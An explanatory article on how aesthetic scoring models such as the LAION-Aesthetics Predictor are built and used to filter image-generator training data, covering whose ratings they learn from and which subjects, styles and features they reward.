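# What automated aesthetic scoring models reward when they are used to curate training data

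## What is an aesthetic scoring model, and how does it select images?

An aesthetic scoring model takes an image and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like it. Researchers build one by gathering images that people have rated, usually on a scale from 1 to 10, and training a model to reproduce the ratings. The model can then score billions of images that nobody has looked at. Developers of text-to-image models, which generate images from written descriptions, use these scores to choose training images. The best-known example is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which LAION, a German non-profit that compiles open datasets, released in 2022. It helped select the training images for the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model.

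### Why developers filter scraped images

A text-to-image model needs hundreds of millions of captioned images to learn from, and in practice these come from the web. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they built what was then the largest public collection. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with "alt-text", the short description shown when an image fails to load. They dropped tiny files and very short captions, then used an automatic check of whether each text matched its image. This check removed around 90% of some 50 billion images, leaving just under 6 billion.

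A picture can have a fitting caption and still not be worth imitating. A blurred product shot with an accurate description, for example, passes the check. LAION says on its dataset page that low-scoring images are useful for training models that recognise pictures, but of limited use for training models that generate them. A recogniser has to cope with ugly photographs, whereas a generator trained on them learns to make more of them.

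Current developers run several filters in a row. *WeLM-Image* (2026), Tencent's report on an image generator for its WeChat app, describes cutting about 5 billion images to about 0.6 billion. Separate steps remove small, blurred, duplicate and unsafe images, and an aesthetic scorer rates the rest. More filtering is not always better. *LACON* (2026) compared models trained on unfiltered, filtered and heavily filtered versions of a collection. The model trained on the filtered version did better than the one trained on the unfiltered version, but the heavily filtered version produced a worse model with gaps in what it could depict.

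### Other scores that developers use

Aesthetic scores differ from measures of technical quality, which cover blur, noise, compression damage and exposure, though the two are easily confused. *UniPercept* (2025) distinguishes the questions "Is this beautiful?" and "Is this technically clean?" A sharp, correctly exposed photograph of a car park is technically clean, but few people would find it beautiful. Some developers therefore score the two separately. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), for example, uses a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to grade each picture from 0 to 100 for aesthetics and again for image quality.

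A text-image similarity score measures how well a caption fits a picture. It usually comes from CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of hundreds of numbers, called its CLIP embedding, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images, so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. Schuhmann and colleagues discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of this kind of filtering, LAION-400M set its threshold at 0.3 and DataComp kept the top 30% of pairs. The car park with the caption "car park" would also score well on this measure. Developers can combine the similarity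 and aesthetic scores. *BlendFusion* (2026), for example, has an optional filter that drops computer-rendered images that score too low on either caption similarity or the LAION aesthetic score.

A preference model learns from choices instead of ratings. People look at two generated images and pick one, and the model learns to predict the pick, usually with the prompt as a further input. PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and MPS are the common ones. OpenAI's report on its DALL-E 2 generator, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), shows how ratings and choices lead to different models even when both use the same embeddings. For aesthetics, the researchers fitted a linear formula to people's average ratings of photographs. For preference, they took 15,000 comparisons and fitted a linear function f such that

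1 / (1 + exp(f(x) − f(y)))

approximates the probability that a person prefers image y to image x. Only the difference between f(x) and f(y) enters the formula, so adding 100 to every output would leave every prediction as it was. Such a model ranks images without saying how good any of them is. An aesthetic score of 5, by contrast, is supposed to mean that people would give the image a 5.

The boundary is not always clear. The scorer in *WeLM-Image* learned from pairwise judgements, but it belongs with the aesthetic scorers because it rates images without a prompt and developers use it to sort training data.

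### From image to number

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is small enough to describe in full. The steps below follow version 2 in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, an open implementation that loads the released weights.

CLIP's standard preparation first shrinks the image so that its shorter side is 224 pixels, then crops it to the central square. The crop removes a third of the width of an ordinary 3:2 photograph, and the shrinking removes any detail too fine for a 224-pixel grid. The square then passes through CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP's image network that works on patches of 14 by 14 pixels and outputs an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. The code rescales this vector to length 1, which keeps only its direction.

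LAION trained only the last part, a network of five layers that reduces the 768 numbers to one. The layers produce 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and finally 1 number. Each output is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant.

The version 2 predictor has no non-linear activations. Neural networks normally apply a non-linear function between layers, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so lets a network treat one feature differently depending on another. In the released code, all four ReLU lines are commented out, so they never run. Only dropout remains between the layers. It blanks out random values during training and does nothing once the scorer is in use.

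### Why the scorer is a single direction

Without those activations, five layers can do no more than one. Take a number x, double it and add 1, then triple the result and add 4. That gives 3(2x + 1) + 4 = 6x + 7, which is again one multiplication and one addition. The same holds when x is a list of numbers and the multipliers are matrices. If e is the embedding, W₁ to W₅ are the weights of the five layers and b₁ to b₅ their constants, then

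s = W₅(W₄(W₃(W₂(W₁e + b₁) + b₂) + b₃) + b₄) + b₅ = w·e + b

Here w is the product W₅W₄W₃W₂W₁, a list of 768 weights, and b is a single number that combines all the constants. The expression w·e is the sum of the numbers in the embedding, each multiplied by its weight. For scoring, the network's 927,969 adjustable values reduce to these 769 numbers.

Because the image's embedding e has length 1, w·e depends only on the angle between e and the fixed vector w. A text-image similarity score works in much the same way, except that it uses the caption's embedding instead of a vector that is the same for every image.

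The idea is older than the LAION predictor. In December 2021 the programmer Katherine Crowson, posting as RiversHaveWings (2021), fitted a linear regression from CLIP embeddings to the average ratings of photographs. Crowson described the result as a direction in CLIP's space that could raise the "aestheticness" of a generated picture, and demonstrated it on a picture of a witch and on variants of *The Starry Night*. LAION used a related method in its image search. It averaged the embeddings of images in each score band, and adding one of these averages to any search query's embedding steers the results towards images with similar scores.

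In a toy version of the formula, the embedding has only three numbers, which measure sunset light, scenery and printed text. Fitting the model to past ratings gives them weights of 2, 1 and −1, respectively, and a constant of 5.

| Picture | Sunset light | Scenery | Printed text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake at noon | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Lake at sunset | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Bus timetable at noon | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
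| Bus timetable at sunset | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |

The noon lake scores 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.1 + 5 = 6.0. Sunset light adds 0.6 to the scores of both the lake and the timetable, which lifts the timetable's score past a cut-off of 5. The formula can't represent a rule that sunset light counts only when there is scenery, but a network with working ReLUs could learn one.

The toy example leaves out the rescaling to length 1. With rescaling, the sunset adds 0.49 to the lake's score and 0.73 to the timetable's, because a larger first number shrinks the other two. CLIP is also far from linear. Its 768 numbers don't correspond to neatly labeled features, and real sunset light may move the embeddings of a lake and a timetable by different amounts. The argument therefore covers only what happens after CLIP, where a feature that moves an embedding by a given amount along w raises the score by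 the same amount whatever else the picture contains. A feature that went with high ratings in the past will tend to point along w, unless other features that usually accompany it already explain the association.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. The aesthetic score is a proxy for ratings, which are themselves a proxy for how good pictures are. A shortcut feature is a property that went with high ratings in the scorer's training data and raises the score without being aesthetic quality. The sunset is clearly a shortcut feature on the timetable, but whether it makes the lake a better picture is debatable.

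Schuhmann (2022) chose the linear design after trying networks of different sizes and with different activation functions. He reports in *LAION-AESTHETICS* that versions with ReLU had slightly lower prediction error, but the linear one gave the most appealing results, "in our subjective view", when he used it to rank LAION's images. The small difference in error suggests that the non-linear versions learned little from the available ratings that the linear one missed.

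### The two versions and the LAION-Aesthetics subsets

Version 1 of the predictor was a linear model that LAION fitted to 5,000 rated AI-generated images (4,000 according to LAION's dataset page). LAION used it to extract one set of 120 million images with scores above 7 from LAION-5B, and another of 8 million with scores above 8. For version 2, Schuhmann added more rated AI images, a set of rated logos and about 250,000 photographs from a competition website. He then used the new predictor to score the 2.37 billion English-captioned images in LAION-5B, and released overlapping subsets with six different minimum scores.

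| Version 2 score | Images | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 or higher | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 or higher | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 or higher | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 or higher | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 or higher | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 or higher | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Scores cluster in the middle of the scale, so a small change in the cut-off can have a very large effect. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 discards 98% of the images. At 6.5, about one image in 3,800 remains. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the predictor, notes that computer-vision researchers commonly treat 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality image and that many use the 6.5+ subset to fine-tune generators. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more select set.

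Scores from the two versions are also not comparable. By LAION's published counts, version 1 scored about 326 million English-captioned images above 6, while version 2 scored 12 million at 6 or higher. A 6 therefore cannot have represented the same degree of human liking in both versions, so a cut-off is meaningful only when the scorer is named.

Stable Diffusion's early training shows how developers used the subsets. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group behind the model, training began at low resolution on English-captioned LAION images with no aesthetic filter, then moved to a high-resolution set. For version 1.2, the developers added 515,000 training steps on images that had an aesthetic score above 5, measured at least 512 by 512 pixels and had a low estimated chance of a watermark. Version 1.4 started from version 1.2 and added 225,000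 steps on the version 2 subset of images scoring 5 or above. Based on the card's figures, about 63% of the training steps behind version 1.4 used aesthetically filtered images.

In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the parent collection. LAION then issued a cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. Taylor and colleagues found that LAION had released no new aesthetic model by January 2026, but the existing predictor is still in use. *EZCAM* (November 2026), a paper on teaching robots to take photographs, uses version 1 to collect and filter its data because it is fast, and uses two newer scorers for evaluation.

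### How a score becomes a selection

The simplest way to use a score is threshold filtering, which keeps only the images that score above a fixed value. *MONET* (2026), an open training set, excludes images with an aesthetic score below 5.0. A developer can also choose what share of images to keep, which then determines the cut-off. *Intern Lumina U2* keeps the top 70% by aesthetic score, which put the cut-off at about 74 out of 100.

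Score-weighted sampling keeps all the images but shows the higher-scored ones to the model more often. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-stage version. The developers sort images into 10,000 categories and decide how often to sample each category based on its size and overall aesthetic quality. Within each category, they sample higher-scored images more often. In the toy example, a threshold of 5 would delete the noon timetable, while weighting would keep it but rarely show it to the model.

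Both methods change only the mix of existing pictures that a model learns from. In reward-guided optimisation, developers instead adjust the generator itself, or the random noise from which it starts an image, so that its output scores higher. This can push the generator towards images that were never photographed or judged by raters, so findings about optimisation do not necessarily apply to filtering.

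To check a scorer, researchers compare its output with human ratings of images that it did not learn from. They usually report two correlations, both of which run from −1 to 1, with 1 as perfect agreement. *Q-Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on image-quality assessment, gives the standard definitions. The linear correlation, PLCC (Pearson linear correlation coefficient), measures how closely scores x and average human ratings y follow a straight line:

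PLCC = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The rank correlation, SRCC (Spearman rank-order correlation coefficient), applies the same formula to positions in the ranking instead of the values themselves. With N images and no ties it simplifies to

SRCC = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between an image's place in the scorer's ranking and its place in the human one.

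Suppose people rate four images 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a scorer gives them 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 6.8. The order is right, so SRCC is 1. PLCC falls to 0.83 because the first three scores are too close together and the fourth is far above them. If the scorer had swapped the top two images, SRCC would be 0.8. Only the order matters to a developer who keeps a fixed share of a collection. The values also matter to a developer who keeps every image scoring at least 5.0, since that threshold admits the second image, which people rated 4.

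## Whose judgements were the scorers trained on?

An aesthetic scorer's output reflects the tastes of the people who rated its training images and the conditions under which they voted. To learn who rated the images for the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, Taylor and colleagues used trace ethnography, which examines the documents people left behind to reconstruct how they made something. The researchers read LAION's announcement, the code and data repositories, and the academic paper behind the largest dataset. On LAION's public chat server they also found an unlisted ten-minute video in which Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, explains how he built the predictor. The video led them to one of the three training datasets, which the announcement names but does not link to.

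### The three sources

The table gives the figures that Taylor and colleagues compiled.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year released | 2012 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of all training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Mean ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |
| Kind of image | Contest photographs | AI-generated images | Logos from LAION-5B |
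| Raters | Members of a photography site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| What a rating measures | Merit within a contest theme | Liking, on an absolute scale | Liking, on an absolute scale |
| Raters' consent | No | Yes | Yes |

The images and votes in AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) came from DPChallenge, a website where photographers enter themed contests and score the entries from 1 to 10 (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012). Each picture received between 78 and 549 votes. Four of the five contests with the most votes per image called for nudes or lingerie. Taylor and colleagues argue that the voters were mostly Western photographers, because the site is in English and less than a third of the world's population was online when they voted. That is a reasonable inference, but nobody surveyed the voters.

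Simulacra Aesthetic Captions came from a chat bot that John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, shared with AI-art communities. Volunteers typed prompts, received generated images and rated them. Biderman, in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, counts over 238,000 images but only 176,000 ratings, so many images had no rating. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings, an average of about 3,000 each. According to the dataset's documentation, its raters largely live in the United States and Europe, and their feedback will "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

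Schuhmann added LAION-Logos so that the predictor could judge images containing text. Eighteen LAION volunteers rated the dataset's images, and its documentation is one sentence long. LAION mentioned 15,000 logos in its announcement, but Taylor and colleagues counted 26,730 images.

These sources differ widely in how many people rated each image. An AVA photograph with an average of about 210 votes and a generated image rated by a single volunteer each count as one training example. One vote in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions therefore has about as much influence as 175 votes on DPChallenge. If the 50 most active volunteers spread their ratings evenly over the images, they supplied the scores for roughly 30% of the predictor's training examples. Single votes are also noisy, which makes it harder to learn from them accurately.

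### What the merged scores leave out

According to Schuhmann, the predictor estimates people's answer to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from ..." The voters on DPChallenge instead judged each photograph as an entry in a contest with a theme such as "Skyscape", so a 6 in one contest is not comparable with a 6 in another. A good portrait with its subject's face in full view might do badly in a contest called "Faceless". The training data would include the low score but not the theme, so the portrait would count as a poor picture.

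AVA's voting patterns suggest that the themes did affect how people scored the photos. Of the 20 contests with the least disagreement among voters, 11 were "free study" contests, which set no subject. Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that voters in themed contests also disagreed about how well the entries fit the theme.

Some themes also drew lower scores. Contest averages clustered around 5.5, the middle of the scale, but "Despair" averaged 4.79, "Fear" 4.80 and "Pain" 4.82. Murray and colleagues conclude that such themes push votes down. But "At Rest" had the lowest average, 4.75, so unpleasantness can't be the whole explanation. An emotion or an abstract idea may be harder to photograph well. A scorer trained on these averages learns from pictures of fear and despair labelled, on average, below 5, the cut-off that Stable Diffusion's developers later used.

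Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the voters give a photograph 2 and the other half give it 8, it averages 5, the same as a photograph that everyone found middling. Murray and colleagues compared pictures with similar averages and found that those with widely spread votes were more often unconventional in style or subject than those with close agreement. They based this on looking through examples, not on a formal measurement. One example, an entry in "Faceless", averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, meaning that votes typically fell about 2.3 points from the average. Many voters found it funny, and others may have found it rude. AVA includes the full spread of votes for every photograph, but Schuhmann trained the predictor on the averages alone.

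### Choices made by eye

Schuhmann built the predictor alone and chose its design partly by looking at the results. He preferred the linear version. He also included each dataset once, without repeating the smaller ones, because this suited his "subjective taste". He says in the video that he can no longer find the code that prepared the training data, and he asks for volunteers to recreate it.

Schuhmann's taste guided the final choices in the predictor's design, but it influenced the scores less than Taylor and colleagues imply when they conclude that the predictor was designed to the taste of one man. The predictor's weights come from fitting other people's ratings, and Schuhmann was choosing between versions that fitted those ratings almost equally well. His choice of datasets probably mattered more, because it determined whose ratings were used.

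The wording of LAION's question seems to have done little harm. It was not based on research on aesthetics, so Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, compared it with alternatives that were. In crowdsourced experiments, some participants were first prompted to think about specific aesthetic concepts. Others rated "aesthetic value", ranked the images or chose between two at a time. LAION's question performed as well as the alternatives, except ranking, which did worse. Offerman also found no significant difference between how much people liked an image and how much they liked its content. However, the samples were small and every image showed a building.

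### How later developers chose their raters

Later developers have recruited and screened raters more deliberately. For the preference model HPSv3, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images. Candidate annotators had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 of these pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair in the main collection, and the researchers trained the model only on pairs where confidence in the majority choice exceeded 95%.

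The entry test screens out careless people, but it also selects for taste. If the 20 judgements are independent, someone who agrees with the artists 80% of the time has a 63% chance of passing, while an equally careful person who agrees 60% of the time has a 5% chance. Of the annotators who passed, 56% were women and 89% were between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues see this as an advantage because such people know current fashions.

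*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which argues against aligning image generators to one universal taste, objects to both steps. It calls the annotator pool narrow and argues that dropping contested pairs removes exactly the cases where unconventional preferences would show. This matches Murray and colleagues' observation about divided votes. But disagreement can also come from inattention. In one pair that Ma and colleagues describe, the annotators took 9.6 seconds on average, but the fastest took 1.3. The filter also allows some dissent, since this pair reached a confidence of 0.98 with eight of nine annotators agreeing.

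Guo and colleagues also overstate how much of HPSv3's training data went through the filter. Of about 1.52 million training pairs, 652,000 came from the filtered collection. Another 250,000 came from an older dataset, where a model trained on hand-picked examples chose which pairs were eligible. The remaining 620,000, or 41%, did not have to pass the 95% test. They were random samples from two other preference datasets and choices by users of the image generator Midjourney.

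Baidu used a compulsory calibration test to screen annotators for ERNIE-Image-Aes, the aesthetic scorer behind its ERNIE-Image generator. According to the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, it introduced the test because it found that people vary considerably in aesthetic sensitivity and that training alone does not reliably improve it. For its 1,000-image test set, the company recruited people with backgrounds in fine arts, design and photography, including from the Central Academy of Fine Arts in Beijing. Annotators saw two images at a time and chose the more aesthetically pleasing one. A Swiss-system tournament, which pairs images with similar records in each round, turned these choices into a ranking.

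When several annotators shared a tournament, their different standards made the results inconsistent, so Baidu had each person complete a separate tournament on an assigned set of images. This keeps each person's judgements coherent, but if the sets do not overlap, each image's score depends on one person's taste, as do most scores in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. Baidu also criticises test sets drawn from sites such as DPChallenge for favouring polished pictures and Western photographic traditions. Its own annotators bring different traditions but are still specialists.

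Other researchers have gone back to untrained raters. According to the Computer Vision Center's *What makes an image beautiful* (2026), ratings often depend more on what a picture means to people than on its visual properties. The centre and its partners therefore collected 10,426 natural scenes with little distinctive content and gathered 100 ratings for each from a pool of about 10,000 people. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) reports that most existing rating collections contain mainly beautiful images, which makes it harder to learn what people find ugly.

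### Whose taste do multimodal models match?

Many newer scorers, including HPSv3 and ERNIE-Image-Aes, start from a vision-language model already trained on huge amounts of text and images. Such a model may favour some people's tastes before it is trained on any aesthetic ratings.

Li, Po and colleagues (2025), in *AesBiasBench*, tested 19 of these models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They used PARA, a set of 31,220 images rated by 438 people whose gender, age and education are on record. Each model labelled every image positive, normal or negative. The researchers then calculated a similarity S(g) between the model's labels and those of each group g, and compared it with the average similarity S̄ across all groups of the same kind, such as all age groups:

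AAS(g) = S(g) − S̄

A model's Aesthetic Alignment Score (AAS) is highest for the group whose taste it matches best. On overall visual appeal, 17 of the 19 models matched women better than men, 17 matched people aged 22 to 25 better than any other age group, and 17 matched university-educated people better than any other education group. With five age groups and five education groups, this is far more consistent than chance would produce, although several models were different sizes of the same system.

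The education result did not hold for every task. On technical qualities such as sharpness and lighting, seven models best matched people from technical secondary schools, more than matched any other education group. Li and colleagues also ran seven models on LAPIS, a collection of 11,723 artworks. Five best matched people with bachelor's degrees, and five best matched Europeans.

The score identifies the closest group, but the gap to the next group could be small. Group size could also affect the result, because a large group's average is less noisy than a small group's. A model could therefore match the large group better even if its scores are no closer to that group's underlying taste. PARA's raters were all between 18 and 40, and the study did not examine race, culture or religion.

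### Is there a shared taste to predict?

The case for a single score is that people's tastes overlap. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* cites studies by the psychologist Edward Vessel and colleagues, which found strong agreement about real-world scenes and much less about novel, visually diverse images. *Beautiful secrets* (2022) reports that in one of these studies, by Vessel and Rubin, the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.46 for real-world images and 0.20 for abstract ones. In a second experiment, shared taste explained about a third of the variation in ratings of natural landscapes and about a fifth for building exteriors.

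With enough raters, even weak agreement gives a very stable average. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the average ratings of two separate groups of k people correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 210 raters in each group, as for a typical AVA photograph, the two groups' averages would correlate at 0.99 for the real-world images (r = 0.46) and 0.98 for the abstract ones (r = 0.20). But one person's ratings correlate with the average of a very large group at only √r, which is 0.68 for the real-world images and 0.45 for the abstract ones. A second group of similar people would therefore give the abstract images nearly the same average ratings, but those averages would explain only 20% of the variation in any one person's ratings. Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists in this statistical sense, but they object to treating it as what each user wants.

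Low correlations don't show whether people disagree about what is good or only about how much each quality matters. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) investigated this with ten public datasets covering about 20,000 raters. It compared models that let people weight shared preferences differently with models that also let some people's preferences run in the opposite direction.

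For faces, giving raters different weights was enough, without allowing for reversed preferences. In a set of attractiveness ratings by 2,501 people, only 1.6% had tastes that ran against the average overall. Knowing 20 of a person's ratings raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings only from 0.59 to 0.62. But for artworks, 28% of raters had the opposite preference to the majority between abstract and figurative art. Photographs, which make up most of the LAION predictor's training data, fell in between. Allowing reversed preferences clearly improved predictions in one dataset but made little difference in another.

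Demographic categories may explain little of these differences. Higashi's models captured what individuals liked, but those preferences did not reveal their self-reported demographic attributes. Offerman found that raters' region made no difference to their scores for buildings. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because two groups' averages can differ slightly while people within each group differ far more. A pool of raters balanced by age and gender could therefore still leave out entire kinds of taste.

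If a developer knows nothing about the eventual viewer, the average rating is a sensible guess because it minimises squared error, but filtering by it is harder to defend. If 72% of people prefer figurative art and 28% prefer abstract art, the figurative works will tend to have higher averages, and a strict cut-off could remove nearly all the abstract ones instead of keeping a 72:28 mix. The size of the minority also depends on who does the rating. Higashi found far fewer people with reversed preferences when a different group rated artworks from the same collection.

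## Which subjects, styles and surface features get high scores?

Art collections make it fairly easy to see what an aesthetic scorer rewards, because their catalogues record each work's subject, artist and medium. Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on two collections and looked at which images scored 6.5 or higher. From the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, they took 249,351 public-domain images, which span 5,000 years but include only 865 from the modern and contemporary department. The other collection was WikiArt, an online encyclopedia edited by volunteers, whose 81,444 images are mostly Western works from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s.

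### The Metropolitan Museum

Only 177 of the museum's images reached 6.5. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs, and most showed landscapes or people. Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, made 55 of the 177. All the artists were Western or Japanese. Nothing from the African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian, ancient West Asian, or Greek and Roman collections scored that high.

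The total of 177 is about one image in 1,400, more than twice the share of LAION's English-captioned images that score as high. The differences between departments matter more, and counts at 6 or higher are a safer basis for comparing them. At the museum's average rate, the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania would have had only about four images at 6.5 or higher, so having none could be partly chance. But it would have had about 80 at 6 or higher, and it had none there either.

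The table shows ten of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6 or higher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 21% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 8.2% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 4.1% |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 3.9% |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 0.7% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0.1% |
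| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 0.03% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0.02% |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0.02% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0% |

Taylor and colleagues describe this pattern as an "imperial gaze", in which white, Western tastes decide what counts as good art. Another possible cause they mention is that the predictor scores photographs of three-dimensional objects, such as pots, masks and statues, below flat pictures of recognisable scenes. Many of the museum's images are photographs of such objects.

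The department figures suggest that this second cause explains much of the gap. European Sculpture and Decorative Arts is as Western as European Paintings, yet its images almost never reached 6, and its median score is almost the same as that of the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Islamic Art images reached 6 more than three times as often as European sculpture images did. Greek and Roman Art, which Western artists copied for centuries, had the lowest median of all 19 departments.

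These comparisons are rough because most departments mix several media. Comparing European paintings with Persian and Indian ones, for example, would be a better test, but Taylor and colleagues did not do this. Being flat is also not enough for a high score. Works in Drawings and Prints scored 6 or higher less often than those in Asian Art, although the Asian collection includes many ceramics and sculptures. Lack of colour may have lowered the scores of the drawings and prints.

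Whatever the cause, a filter that removes objects would also remove much of the African and Oceanian art in museums, because much of that art consists of carvings, masks and other objects. A cut-off of 5, which Stable Diffusion's developers used, would discard at least half of the images in 15 of the 19 departments. Even a cut-off of 4.5, the lowest in the LAION-Aesthetics subsets, would discard at least half of the Greek and Roman images and at least half of the ancient West Asian ones.

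### Realistic and abstract painting

WikiArt consists mainly of paintings, so it largely avoids the problem of photographed objects. It classifies works by genre (what they show) and by style. The table gives some of the highest- and lowest-scoring categories.

| Category | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or higher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Genre* | | | | |
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 | 11.7% |
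| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 | 3.8% |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 5.36 | 11 | 0.6% |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 | 0% |
| *Style* | | | | |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 | 5.9% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 | 4.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 | 0.5% |
| Pop Art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 2 | 0.1% |
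| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 | 0% |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored 6.5 or higher. The differences between individual artists are even larger. Among painters of French city streets, 208 of Édouard Cortès's 214 pictures and 168 of Antoine Blanchard's 170 scored 6.5 or higher. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 pictures did, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 or Andy Warhol's 107.

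Cortès and Blanchard also account for most of the cityscapes' lead. Their 384 pictures make up 0.5% of the collection but about 16% of the pictures that reached 6.5. If all 384 count as cityscapes, only 3.9% of the other cityscapes reached 6.5, almost the same rate as landscapes. The two painters are best known for evening scenes of Paris, with lit shop windows reflected in wet pavements, so the predictor may be responding more to that light and atmosphere than to cities.

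Taylor and colleagues point out that Picasso, Warhol and Dalí were more influential than the painters who outscored them. This is a weak objection because the scorer is supposed to predict liking, and many people would probably rather look at a Cortès street than a Cubist portrait. The more serious problem is that filtering by score can exclude art that a minority likes. In Higashi's analysis, 28% of raters went against the majority on abstract and figurative art, but a cut-off of 6.5 would remove all 4,968 of WikiArt's abstract paintings.

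### Where the top web images come from

For the LAION-Aesthetics subsets, which have no such catalogue, Taylor and colleagues looked at the images' web addresses. The 25 most common domains supply about 36% of the images scoring at least 4.5. Most are online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts, such as Shopify, Getty Images and WordPress. Among images scoring at least 6.5, the top 25 domains supply about 52%. Thirteen domains are on both lists. The other 12 on the higher-scoring list are mainly smaller sites where artists and photographers show or sell their own work, including DeviantArt, Redbubble, SmugMug, Flickr and 500px. Robert Harding, a small nature-photography agency, ranks 25th.

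A good scorer should produce this result to some extent, because people post pictures on 500px for others to admire, while shops post pictures of things for sale. But it also gives a small number of sites a large influence on generators fine-tuned on the 6.5+ subset. Taylor and colleagues object that this work may be driving the development of systems that have already taken jobs from artists, and that the artists never consented.

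### Text, colour and polish

Scores for web images also vary with features that have little to do with artistic style. In *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) used version 2 of the predictor to score 39 million large, roughly square images from Re-LAION-5B. They divided the range of scores into ten equal bands and looked at samples from each. Images in the lowest bands had a lot of text and little colour, while the highest bands contained paintings and professional-looking photographs, usually with a clear main subject and attractive colours. They judged that the scores generally matched human perception and removed the bottom five bands, about a third of the images.

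Low scores make sense for web banners crammed with small print, but a generator needs other images with text, such as posters, book covers and diagrams, to learn to draw letters. Merchant and colleagues used a separate text detector to keep images with either almost no text or large, legible text. Only about 4,000 of the 39 million images had enough large text to qualify, and the aesthetic cut-off may have removed some of those.

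An image of a page full of text may be too hard for a model to learn from at 256 by 256 pixels but useful later in training, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Lee, of the image-generation company Krea. A developer cannot tell from a single aesthetic score which images to postpone and which to discard.

Merchant and colleagues then sorted the images scoring above 6 into groups by average brightness. The brightest groups contained many product photographs on white backgrounds, including a noticeable number of diamond rings. They suspect that a pretty object on an empty background can score as well as a carefully composed portrait. To reduce the number of product photographs, they removed the brightest 28% of the full 39 million images.

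Some ring pictures scored above 6, while the museum's objects usually scored below 5, even though museums also tend to photograph objects against plain backdrops. The rings' gloss and sparkle may explain the difference. Most product shots may also score low, with only the most attractive rings scoring above 6, since Merchant and colleagues did not report what share of ring pictures did so.

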